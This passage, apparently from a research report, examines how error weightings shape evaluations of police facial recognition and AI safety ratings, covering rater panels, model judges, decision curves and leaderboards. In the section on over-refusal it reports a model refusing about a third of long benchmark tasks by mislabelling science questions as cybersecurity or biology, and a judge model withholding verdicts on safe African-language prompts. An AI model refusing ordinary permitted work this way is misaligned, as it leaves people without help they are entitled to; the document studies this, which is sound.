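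An official inspection in November 2026 weakened the defence further. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, says some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before any arrest. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a seller of face-comparison software, says the inspectors reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned a possible match. If that is right and covers the same kind of search, the police now get leads more often than they did before the brief tightening.

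Some of the conflict was about old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec cut its false match rate for the worst-affected group from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. The Home Office has also bought a replacement from another company, and says the police can use it without significant differences between groups. In December 2025 it planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published in November 2026, says forces can start using a new algorithm in 2027. The Home Office also promises a watchdog and a legal requirement to test for bias. But a bias test alone wouldn't determine the threshold, because software can treat every group equally at several thresholds with very different balances of misses and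 false matches.

### The people who could change the setting

A threshold is evidence of how someone weighs errors only if that person could have changed it and knew what would happen. The police chiefs nearly meet both conditions. They had test results on bias and had seen the number of leads fall. But the police disagreed about how to weigh the errors. The national council first chose fewer false matches, and the forces, which had to solve the cases, persuaded it to choose more leads.

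People whose pictures were in the database had no part in either decision. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones said that the Home Office had draft results in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The public report came out in December 2025. Even the ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard about the problem only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Preston and colleagues complained that nobody had told the affected communities.

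Which errors an institution counts can also affect how heavily it seems to weigh each kind. A police force notices when it gets fewer leads, but it may never learn that an innocent person spent an afternoon answering questions. Meta hears from users who appeal against a removal, while someone who leaves Facebook because of threats may not tell the company why. Meta may also have acted for reasons unrelated to either error. EFF said it supported such moves "regardless of their political motivation".

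The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) later drew on a public consultation and a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales about their awareness of facial recognition, how acceptable they found its uses, and their concerns. Approval of the technology doesn't show how someone weighs false matches against missed ones, because a supporter could still want a threshold of 0.90. The people most at risk of a false match might not want the strictest setting, since benefit claimants in the welfare experiments put no more weight on wrongful rejections than other people did. Researchers could show people the number of correct and false matches at each threshold and ask which they would choose, and could include people whose pictures are in the database.

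## Rating studies: how safety scores for language models depend on who judges

The laboratory that tested the police software could count the errors because it knew who was in each photograph. Testers have no such answer key for a chatbot's reply to a question about abortion or poisons, so they ask people, or another AI model, whether the reply is safe, and the result can depend on whom they ask.

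### How testers make a safety score

Testers choose prompts, collect the model's answers and have raters judge them. They combine the ratings into one verdict per answer and decide what share of answers must be acceptable. A false positive is a harmless answer that a rater flags as unsafe, and a false negative is a harmful answer that a rater passes.

The choice of prompts affects how much each kind of model error counts, even before anyone rates the answers. If every prompt is a harmful request, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, because the test can't detect over-refusal. The number of answers per prompt matters too, because a tester who collects twenty and keeps only the worst is measuring something close to a worst case.

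The rating form can make raters stricter without any instruction to be strict. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked American raters 16 safety questions about each chatbot conversation, and counted a conversation as unsafe for any rater who answered yes at least once. This catches many kinds of harm, but it also gives each rater 16 chances to raise a false alarm. If a rater wrongly answered yes to 2% of the questions at random, 28% of harmless conversations would count as unsafe for that rater.

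Testers who use a rating scale have to decide where "unsafe" begins. On a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4, counting every rating above 0 as unsafe produces fewer misses but more false alarms than counting only 3 and 4. Pass marks also affect which errors developers try to avoid. A company whose model must handle 99% of harmful requests safely but answer only 80% of harmless ones has good reason to make the model refuse when in doubt.

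### Twelve raters and one answer

Suppose twelve people rate a chatbot's answer. One of the eight in group X calls it unsafe, as do three of the four in group Y.

| Combining rule | Share who say "unsafe" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 33% (4 of 12) | Pass |
| Average of the two groups' shares, fail above 50% | 44% | Pass |
| Majority of the worst group | 75% (3 of 4 in Y) | Fail |
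| Any single objection | 33% (4 of 12) | Fail |

The rule determines both the error weight and whether the average or the worst case counts. If we treat the share of raters who object as the chance that the answer would harm a user, the threshold rule 1/(1 + w) applies. A simple majority then corresponds to a w of 1. A tester who looks at all twelve raters should fail the answer only if w is at least 2, while one who looks only at group Y should fail it if w is at least 1/3. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether a tester who fails the answer is especially worried about missed harm or about group Y.

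Recruitment can also change the verdict. If each group kept objecting at the same rate, a simple majority of the panel would fail the answer once group Y made up more than 60% of it. With jury learning, a method for predicting the verdicts of different panels, the user chooses this mix explicitly.

The worst-group rule is also more sensitive to chance. If every rater in both groups had a one-in-three chance of objecting, at least three of the four raters in Y would still object to about one answer in nine. A tester who applied the rule to thousands of answers would find many apparent cultural differences that would disappear with more raters.

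### Raters in two countries, 21 and 75

DICES has enough raters to reduce that problem. Aroyo and colleagues built it from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For 990 conversations, they recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States, and collected 60 to 70 ratings of each conversation. They say most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation. For another 350 conversations, they recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups, and later dropped 19 for careless work.

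Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the majority of raters about 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. Random carelessness would probably have produced a more even split, so the experts seem to have had a lower threshold or a wider definition of harm. They also write the company's rating guidelines, and may have had rules in mind that the other raters didn't. The majority rule explains some of the gap as well, because a conversation that 45% of raters called unsafe still counted as safe.

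In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and each of the 4,554 comments had at least three raters from every region.

People agreed with others from their own region barely more than with people from elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between them. Davani and colleagues had deliberately chosen many contentious comments, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher. But the figures give little support to the idea that Latin America or Western Europe has a single standard of offensiveness.

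Some of the ratings may have been guesses. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China. Americans probably didn't find English comments harder to follow. They may just have been more willing to admit confusion, and if so, some of what looks like a difference in values in the remaining ratings could be a difference in candour.

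In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics of their choice and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect". The ratings measure what people like, which is broader than safety. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Rankings from only 100 people were very noisy, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance.

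Refusals lowered an answer's score more than disclaimers did, such as a statement that an AI has no personal opinions. The participants had written the requests themselves and presumably thought them reasonable. Strangers reading the same requests might have minded the refusals less.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. The model picked using the ratings of 100 white Americans seemed to serve the American sample as a whole better than the one picked by a representative panel of 100, but it served non-white people worse. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. No choice could please everyone, since even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of beating three randomly chosen rivals.

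### Unsafe to only one part of the world

In the largest follow-up, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reviewed 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and basic demographics such as age and gender. These included DICES, D3CODE and PRISM.

One study of eight datasets grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. Knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings in six of the datasets, even after allowing for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was statistically reliable but small. Across all eight datasets, adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.6%, so most of that variation remained unexplained.

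Saakyan and colleagues then grouped countries into four quadrants. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize tolerance and participation. They looked for items that the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably judge unsafe.

| Dataset | Items compared | Unsafe to exactly one quadrant | Unsafe only to the traditional, survival quadrant |
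|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE (AI-generated images) | 887 | 123 (13.9%) | 85 |
| DICES | 990 | 130 (13.1%) | 107 |
| D3CODE | 4,453 | 485 (10.9%) | 289 |
| CREHate (hate speech) | 1,562 | 174 (11.1%) | No raters from this quadrant |

They conclude that leaving out a quadrant could make testers miss about 10% of unsafe items. But the table's percentages are shares of all the items compared, not of the unsafe ones, so they support a slightly different claim.

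Counting these items as misses also assumes that an item is unsafe if one quadrant objects to it, which is a worst-group rule. That assumption matters for the DICES row, which compares only Indian and American raters. Most Indian raters judged the 107 conversations in the last column unsafe, while most American raters judged them safe. Passing these conversations would be a miss by the Indian standard, and flagging them would be a false alarm by the American one.

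The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. Saakyan and colleagues counted an item if the probability that exactly one quadrant objected was above 50%, a choice they say assumes that misses are serious errors. At a cutoff of 70%, the share of items counted fell from 10% to about 3%. The lower cutoff admits items with weak evidence. If an item had three raters in each of two quadrants, two objections from one quadrant and none from the other would be enough. Two groups with an identical 30% rate of objection would produce a difference at least that large for about 17% of items. Most items had many more raters than that, so chance can't explain all of the 10%, but it probably explains some of it.

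Collecting ratings from every quadrant is expensive, and some researchers use language models as stand-ins. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) uses models as raters for different demographic groups. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models as substitutes for raters from each quadrant. On the D3CODE comments, the models did not consistently get a higher F1 than a rule that called everything unsafe. Models trained on the ratings were somewhat better at finding items that divided the quadrants, with an F1 of up to 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything. These trained models may help a tester decide which items to send to human raters first, but they don't replace those raters.

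### When a model is the judge

Most large safety tests now use a language model to rate answers because human raters are slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science compared one such judge with human annotators in its ten-language test. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on about 5% or less.

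Human annotators rated both models within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language, so in Japanese the judge's errors could be larger than the gap the test was meant to detect. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The judge often passed such answers, which suggests that it rated the models as safer than the annotators did.

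In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The chatbot explained what the test needed and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user. This looks like a disagreement about what counts as harmful help, but the judge may instead have missed the privacy problem.

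Local law and manners also affected the labels. Some prompts tested whether a model would help infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators for Cantonese worked in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so there was no copyright to infringe. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A judge that looks for an explicit "I can't help with that" might miss a polite refusal.

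Different judges can also apply different standards to the same answer. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same answers in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers about regulated matters such as finance unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice. The other judges called most of them safe. A developer could therefore change its model's safety score considerably by changing the judge.

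High agreement figures can be misleading. Another judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across languages for 98.7% of the answers about regulated matters, but it called nearly all of them safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. After correcting for chance, its agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. All six judges were more consistent about whether a reply to a violent or criminal request was a refusal, which is easier to tell from the text.

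Translation matters less when the task has a checkable answer, such as whether an agent found the right fact, than when the judge must decide whether an answer is too encouraging. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task correctly. On search tasks, its agreement with human labels was at least 0.958 in all eleven languages, and translation changed at most two of 97 verdicts in any language.

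Testers can't assume that a judge model works in a new language, and many don't check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never compared the judge with human ratings. It also describes a comparison in Indian languages in which people and models agreed moderately (0.49) when choosing the better of two answers, but less (0.31) when scoring answers one at a time. Agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. National institutes have started to take more care. Their later joint test of agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judge models and had people check both.

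### Refusing too much and helping too much

Testers' measurements of a model's errors depend on the raters' own errors. If refusal counts as the positive result, a safety-trained model's false positive is refusing a safe request (*over-refusal*), and its false negative is helping with a harmful one (*harmful compliance*). Separate benchmarks often measure the two. XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often models refuse safe requests, while SORRY-Bench tests them on 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. According to *PowerBench* (2026), XSTest and OR-Bench showed that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. This would happen if the models differed mostly in the refusal thresholds their developers chose.

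Developers now often publish both rates. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives figures that imply the following errors:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to harmful requests | 0.73% | 2.16% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.71% | 0.06% |

Which model is better depends on w and on how common harmful requests are. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Opus 4.6 is better for anyone with a w above about 0.45. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Opus 4.6 would prevent 1.4 harmful responses in every 100,000 requests but add about 650 needless refusals. It would then be better only for someone who thought one harmful response was worse than about 450 needless refusals. The true figure could be far from 450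 because real requests differ from test prompts. Even so, a balanced test makes the more cautious model look better than it would to most ordinary users.

Nearly all of Mythos Preview's extra failures concerned illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5%. Someone who judged the models by their worst category would see a much larger gap than the 1.4 points between their averages.

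Later models show both a shift in the threshold and what looks like real improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The following month it said that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

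A low over-refusal rate on a developer's own test doesn't guarantee few refusals elsewhere. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, after flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". It passed such tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. One included the older model's answers, so a refusal lowered the score only by the difference in quality between the two models. The other counted every refusal as a failure. A hospital laboratory that can't use the older model's answers would want the second score, while a casual user might hardly notice the switch between models.

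The evidence on languages is clearer for harmful compliance than for over-refusal. *PowerBench* cites tests in which four models produced unsafe content less often in English than in any other language tested. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other European languages, and that training in several languages could improve safety without reducing general knowledge. The gap between languages therefore results largely from how developers train their models, and is weak evidence of what speakers of those languages would accept.

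If models simply had a higher threshold for refusing in languages other than English, they should also refuse fewer harmless requests in those languages. *PowerBench* describes mixed results. In one comparison, refusals of harmless prompts did not differ clearly between English and African languages. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, one of the two models refused a few neutral requests in English but none in Swahili. The summary of Anthropic's April report describes minimal differences between seven languages in how models handled harmful requests, but all seven, including Arabic and Russian, are widely spoken.

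Models used as judges can also over-refuse. *AfriGuard* (2026) asked models to judge prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. On safe prompts, Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgment, or had it blocked, in 12 of 350 English cases (3.4%) and 40 of 370 African-language cases (10.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had no such failures in 823 cases. A tester who counted blocked judgments as "unsafe" would make African-language prompts look more dangerous than the same prompts in English.

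### Telling labels from weights

When raters disagree, they may have different ideas of harm or different thresholds for flagging it, and existing data can hint at which. If two groups rank answers in the same order of harmfulness and differ only in their thresholds, the strict group should also flag everything the lenient group flags. The DICES experts and raters came close to this pattern, since only 4% of conversations were judged unsafe by the raters but not by the experts.

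Three of the most divisive D3CODE comments suggest that regions disagree about which comments are more offensive, not just about how offensive a comment must be to get the label. Most raters in the Arab region called a comment about transgender athletes offensive but not one that mocked Christian supporters of Donald Trump. Most raters in the Indian region did the reverse. This couldn't happen if both regions ranked the comments the same way and differed only in their thresholds. But there may have been only three raters per region, so one person's change of mind could reverse a regional majority.

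*Signal detection theory*, which researchers developed in the 1940s and 1950s to study tasks such as reading radar screens, offers a better test. It separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their readiness to say yes. Bakalar and colleagues applied it at Facebook to people who label content. Let H be the share of harmful answers that a group of raters flags (its sensitivity) and F its false positive rate. The group's ability is

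d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The group's readiness to flag is

β = exp(−d′ × (z(H) + z(F))/2).

β is the strength of evidence the group needs before it flags an answer. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which used the method on people looking for hazards in images, calls a β below 1 liberal, meaning quick to say yes, and a β above 1 conservative. If raters know how common harmful answers are and choose the best threshold for their values, then w is the number of harmless answers per harmful one, divided by β. With equal numbers of each, w is simply 1/β.

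| | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | d′ | β | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Group 2 | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Group 3 | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this invented example, groups 1 and 2 are equally good at recognising harm, but group 2 gives about seven times as much weight to a missed harmful answer as group 1 does. Group 3 is worse at recognising harm, since it catches no more harmful answers than group 1 and flags over four times as many harmless ones.

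The calculation needs an answer key, which cultural comparisons lack. To build one, researchers could first show full conversations to people from each culture, with no time limit, and ask whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. They would then use the conversations on which nearly everyone agreed as the key, and use those that divided the cultures to measure labelling disagreement.

New raters from the same cultures would then see the agreed conversations with some of the context hidden. For example, a chatbot might explain how much of a medicine is lethal, and the hidden part would show whether the user is a nurse checking a prescription or someone angry with a relative. Raters would be uncertain without that detail, so they would make errors that researchers could count. The researchers would tell them that half the conversations were harmful, because people who expect more harm will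 flag more conversations even if they weigh errors the same way.

If the cultures disagreed in the first stage but had similar values of β in the second, they would differ mainly about labels. Agreement in the first stage with different values of β would more likely reflect different weights, and a difference in d′ would suggest a difference in skill or familiarity with the language. Researchers could check the result by telling all raters that a miss now counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Raters who understood the task should then flag more, and groups that had differed only in their weights should give more similar ratings.

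If a group flags everything or nothing, its z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could spot AI teammates, added half a case to the flags and one to the total. Bakalar and colleagues warn that the theory gives wrong estimates when cases fall into three clusters instead of two, which could happen if satire, for instance, looked unlike both ordinary jokes and real threats.

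Rating scales can add another complication. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If a safety test counts every rating above zero as unsafe, people who favour the middle will seem stricter than they are, and if it counts only the top ratings, they will seem more lenient. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem, although people may still differ in how readily they say yes to a researcher.

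## Methods that report results under many weightings

A tester who publishes one score has to favour one group's weight over the others, even if researchers have measured exactly how each group weighs errors. The tester can avoid this by publishing results for a range of weights and letting readers look up the result for their own. Medical researchers have done this since 2006, and a few AI leaderboards now let users set the weights.

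### Net benefit and decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis* in 2006 to judge medical tests and prediction models. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, the usual statistical measures didn't show whether a test was worth using, and a full analysis of every consequence was too unwieldy for routine research. Vickers and Elkin's measure, *net benefit*, counts the real cases a system catches and subtracts a penalty for false positives:

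net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n)/w,

where n is the number of cases. If w is 10, ten false positives cancel out one catch. Filter A from the earlier example, with 450 catches and 380 wrongful flags, has a net benefit of (450 − 38)/10,000, or 0.0412. That is as good as catching 412 harmful posts with no wrongful flags at all.

The table compares filters A and B with two options that need no software, flagging nothing and flagging everything.

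| w | Threshold 1/(1 + w) | Flag nothing | Filter B | Filter A | Flag everything | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.0125 | −0.1450 | −4.7000 | Flag nothing |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0255 | 0.0070 | −0.9000 | B |
| 2.85 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.0317 | −0.2833 | A and B tie |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0341 | 0.0412 | −0.0450 | A |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | 0.0453 | Flag everything |

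A *decision curve* plots these values against the threshold. For someone who thinks a miss and a wrongful flag are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, and B is better by the equivalent of 185 extra catches per 10,000 posts. For someone with a w of 10, the threshold is 0.09, and A is better by about 71 catches. Readers who aren't sure of their weight can still use the curve, because B is best for any w between about 0.27 and 2.85, and A is best for any w between about 2.85 and 182.

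A curve is harder to read than a score, especially when a chart shows 50 models. But most readers only need to know where the order changes. Here, B is better for readers who would accept fewer than 2.85 wrongful flags to avoid a miss, and A is better for those who would accept more.

Filters A and B have fixed thresholds, but for a system that gives scores, the tester moves the threshold to 1/(1 + w) for each weight w and counts the errors again. This works well only if the scores are calibrated. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a second curve that shows the best net benefit the model could reach if its probabilities were corrected. In their simulated example, the correction would help substantially at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. A buyer who saw only the first curve might reject a model that needed only this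 correction.

Net benefit can also show which model to use when other statistics don't. *Decision curve analysis*, an article on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the higher AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model to use. Net benefit accounts for both, because inaccurate probabilities lead to more errors at the doctor's chosen threshold.

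Readers in countries with a different base rate can redo the calculation if the tester publishes sensitivity and the false positive rate. They first multiply sensitivity by their own base rate. They then multiply the false positive rate by their own share of harmless cases, divide that by w, and subtract the result from the first number.

### Cost curves and averages over weights

Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed a similar chart, the *cost curve*, for computer science. According to *Elaboration on Two Points*, it plots expected cost against a single quantity that combines the costs of the errors with the base rate, so a tester can use it without knowing the costs or the base rate. A classifier with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line. The tester can add confidence intervals to show where one classifier is significantly better than another.

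Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with the *Brier curve*, a version that has the same horizontal axis but measures loss instead of benefit. At any weight, both charts favour the same model. On the Brier curve, the penalties for a miss and a false positive add up to 2, so at w = 1 the loss is the error rate, about 4.3% for filter A and 2.5% for filter B. At w = 10 the loss is 1.6% for filter A and 2.9% for filter B.

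The area under a model's Brier curve is its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a real case, 0 otherwise). A tester who reports this score therefore averages over every possible weight. But the score spreads the weights the same way as the defence of AUC by Flach and colleagues, so half of the average comes from weights below 1, which are of little use to doctors screening for cancer.

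In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by averaging only over a range that users consider plausible. Their method moves any predicted probability outside the range to the nearest end and calculates the Brier score. It then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment, and divides by the width of the range.

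They tried this on four models that predict breast cancer, which doctors use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts disagree about whether to offer it at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which corresponds to weights between about 32 and 59. One model, which Flores and colleagues had tuned for a 2% threshold, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best score over the disputed range, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662, and it still ranked first after moderate changes to the ends of the range. Doctors could therefore choose a model without first deciding which threshold was right.

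Machine learning researchers seldom evaluate classifiers under many weightings. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that more than half of the relevant papers at ICML and FAccT used accuracy, while AUC was the most common metric at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or similar measures. These percentages are approximate because a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the papers. In medicine, by contrast, a search for "decision curve analysis" found more than 3,400 results for 2022 alone, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*.

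Averaging over weights still requires deciding whose costs are larger. Suppose half of a platform's users have a w of 1 and half have a w of 10. These same weights can favor either filter. If everyone minds a miss equally, the second half must mind wrongful flags less than the first half does, and filter B has the lower average cost. If everyone minds a wrongful flag equally, the second half must mind misses ten times as much as the first half does, and filter A has the lower average cost.

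Millard and colleagues show that averaging net benefit assumes the first of these situations, while the Brier score assumes that the harms of a false positive and a false negative always add up to the same total. Neither assumption holds in general. For example, an older man has fewer years of life to lose from a missed prostate cancer and a higher risk of complications from a biopsy, so both harms change with age. Comparing systems at one weight at a time is safer than averaging, unless someone can defend the assumption behind the average.

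### Results that readers can re-weight

Testers can avoid committing to one summary rule in the same way, by plotting each system's score against the power-mean exponent or the speaker-weighting exponent τ. Readers can then see at which exponents the systems' ranking changes, as it did for assistants A and B in the five-language ministry example.

The crossing point is easier to use if the tester states it as a share of the total weight. When languages 1 to 4 count equally, A has the better weighted mean as long as language 5 gets less than two sevenths of the total, or about 29%. An official can judge whether 29% is too much for one language without needing to understand τ.

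Blasi and colleagues reported results at both ends of the τ scale, where either every speaker or every language counts equally. Most language technologies did substantially better when speakers counted equally. Someone who saw only those results would have a much more favorable view of the technologies.

Readers can apply their own weights only if testers publish the score for each group, a practice researchers call *disaggregated evaluation*. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test with 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong is 90% accurate. A reader who has both scores and wants the groups to count equally can calculate an accuracy of 50% instead.

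Testers still have to choose which groups to report, and a poor choice can hide a problem. Barocas and colleagues discuss *Gender Shades*, a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for all women or all people with darker skin, so separate tables by sex and by skin colour would have understated the problem. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two existing test sets. The researchers built a new test set from official photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

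It also matters which error rates a report includes. Barocas and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that unlocks an office. If it wrongly recognises a stranger, the employer may lose property, and if it fails to recognise an employee, that person can't get in to work. A report that gave only one of these error rates would leave out the harm to either the employer or the employee.

A gap between groups can also have a cause unrelated to the groups themselves. In an American government test, face-recognition systems failed more often to match photographs of Asian people than photographs of other people, possibly because more time had passed between the photographs in each pair. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best treated as exploratory, because those evaluations rarely account for every such factor.

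All of these results are less certain for small groups, including the point at which the order changes. Suppose filter A flags everything that filter B flags, and more. With 10,000 posts, a 95% confidence interval for the crossing point of 2.85 runs from about 2.3 to 3.5. With 1,000 posts from a small language community, the same rates would give an interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.5, and someone in that community with a w of 4 couldn't tell which filter to choose. Testers should therefore publish the number of cases and an interval with each group's results.

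Some people may not want testers to measure their group at all. Barocas and colleagues note that recording people's race or gender in a dataset can itself be harmful, and that collecting more data from disadvantaged groups places an extra burden on them. If a community refuses to be measured for these reasons, there will be no score for that community to re-weight.

### When one system wins under every weight

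*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* argues that a tester can declare one classifier better than another only if it *dominates*, meaning that it does at least as well whatever the error costs and base rates. Neither filter A nor filter B dominates the other. But people who disagree about w may still agree on its limits. If one group puts w at 5 and another at 50, both should choose A, without needing to settle on a figure. If the groups say 2 and 10, the tester should report that the order changes at 2.85. The groups then know that their disagreement affects the choice, and they only have to decide whether w is above or below 2.85.

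When a score is a weighted average of two results, a system that leads on both results leads under every weighting. In *LivingArena* (2026), language models write questions for one another and answer them, and a model's score combines the two skills. GPT-5.5 came first on each skill alone, so it would come first under any weighting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview came second on answers alone but dropped to fifth once questions made up a quarter of the score.

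The commercial models that Hakimov and colleagues tested also led under any weighting of the 24 official EU languages, but their lead over the best open-weight model ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. A buyer who needs an open-weight model for privacy or cost reasons would therefore give up much less performance in Greek than in Irish.

Whether one system scores highest in every category depends on how the tester divides the results. Romanou and colleagues sorted exam questions by how much the answer depends on a place, from mathematics to local customs. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average for all four kinds of question, so no weighting of the kinds could have put another model first. But it did not score highest in every language. A report that gave only the scores by kind of question would make the choice of model look settled.

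Changing the labels can also create or remove dominance. Suppose the 100 harmful posts that filter A catches and filter B leaves up are all jokes about a religious festival, and one community considers them harmless. By that community's labels, both filters catch 350 harmful posts and miss 50, but A wrongly flags 480 harmless posts and B only 95. B is now better at every weight. A decision curve drawn from one set of labels leaves out this disagreement, so testers need a separate curve for each set of labels that a substantial group would defend.

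### Leaderboards with changeable weights

Several benchmark makers have tested whether their rankings stay the same when the weights change. *StoreBench* (2026) scores AI agents that run online shops, and *BankerToolBench* (2026) scores agents on investment-banking tasks. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tests models that add record-keeping code to programs. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examines the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six tests.

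| | Weightings tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *StoreBench* | 3 | The top four stayed in order, and the fifth and sixth swapped |
| *BankerToolBench* | Several, including triple weight for each category in turn | GPT-5.4 stayed first, and no model moved more than one place |
| *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* | 512 | The top two never changed, and two middle models swapped places in two programming languages |
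| Sha and Zhao | 10,000 at random | The winner changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once |

The Open LLM Leaderboard was less stable partly because it had thousands of models and the random weights varied widely. When Sha and Zhao kept the weights close to equal, the winner changed in only 12% of cases. The overall winner ranked 441st in mathematics, so it was a poor choice for anyone who cared mostly about mathematics.

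Equal weights were not neutral either, because they counted much the same information twice. Two of the six tests ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.96). When Sha and Zhao removed one of the two, the overall winner fell to fourth.

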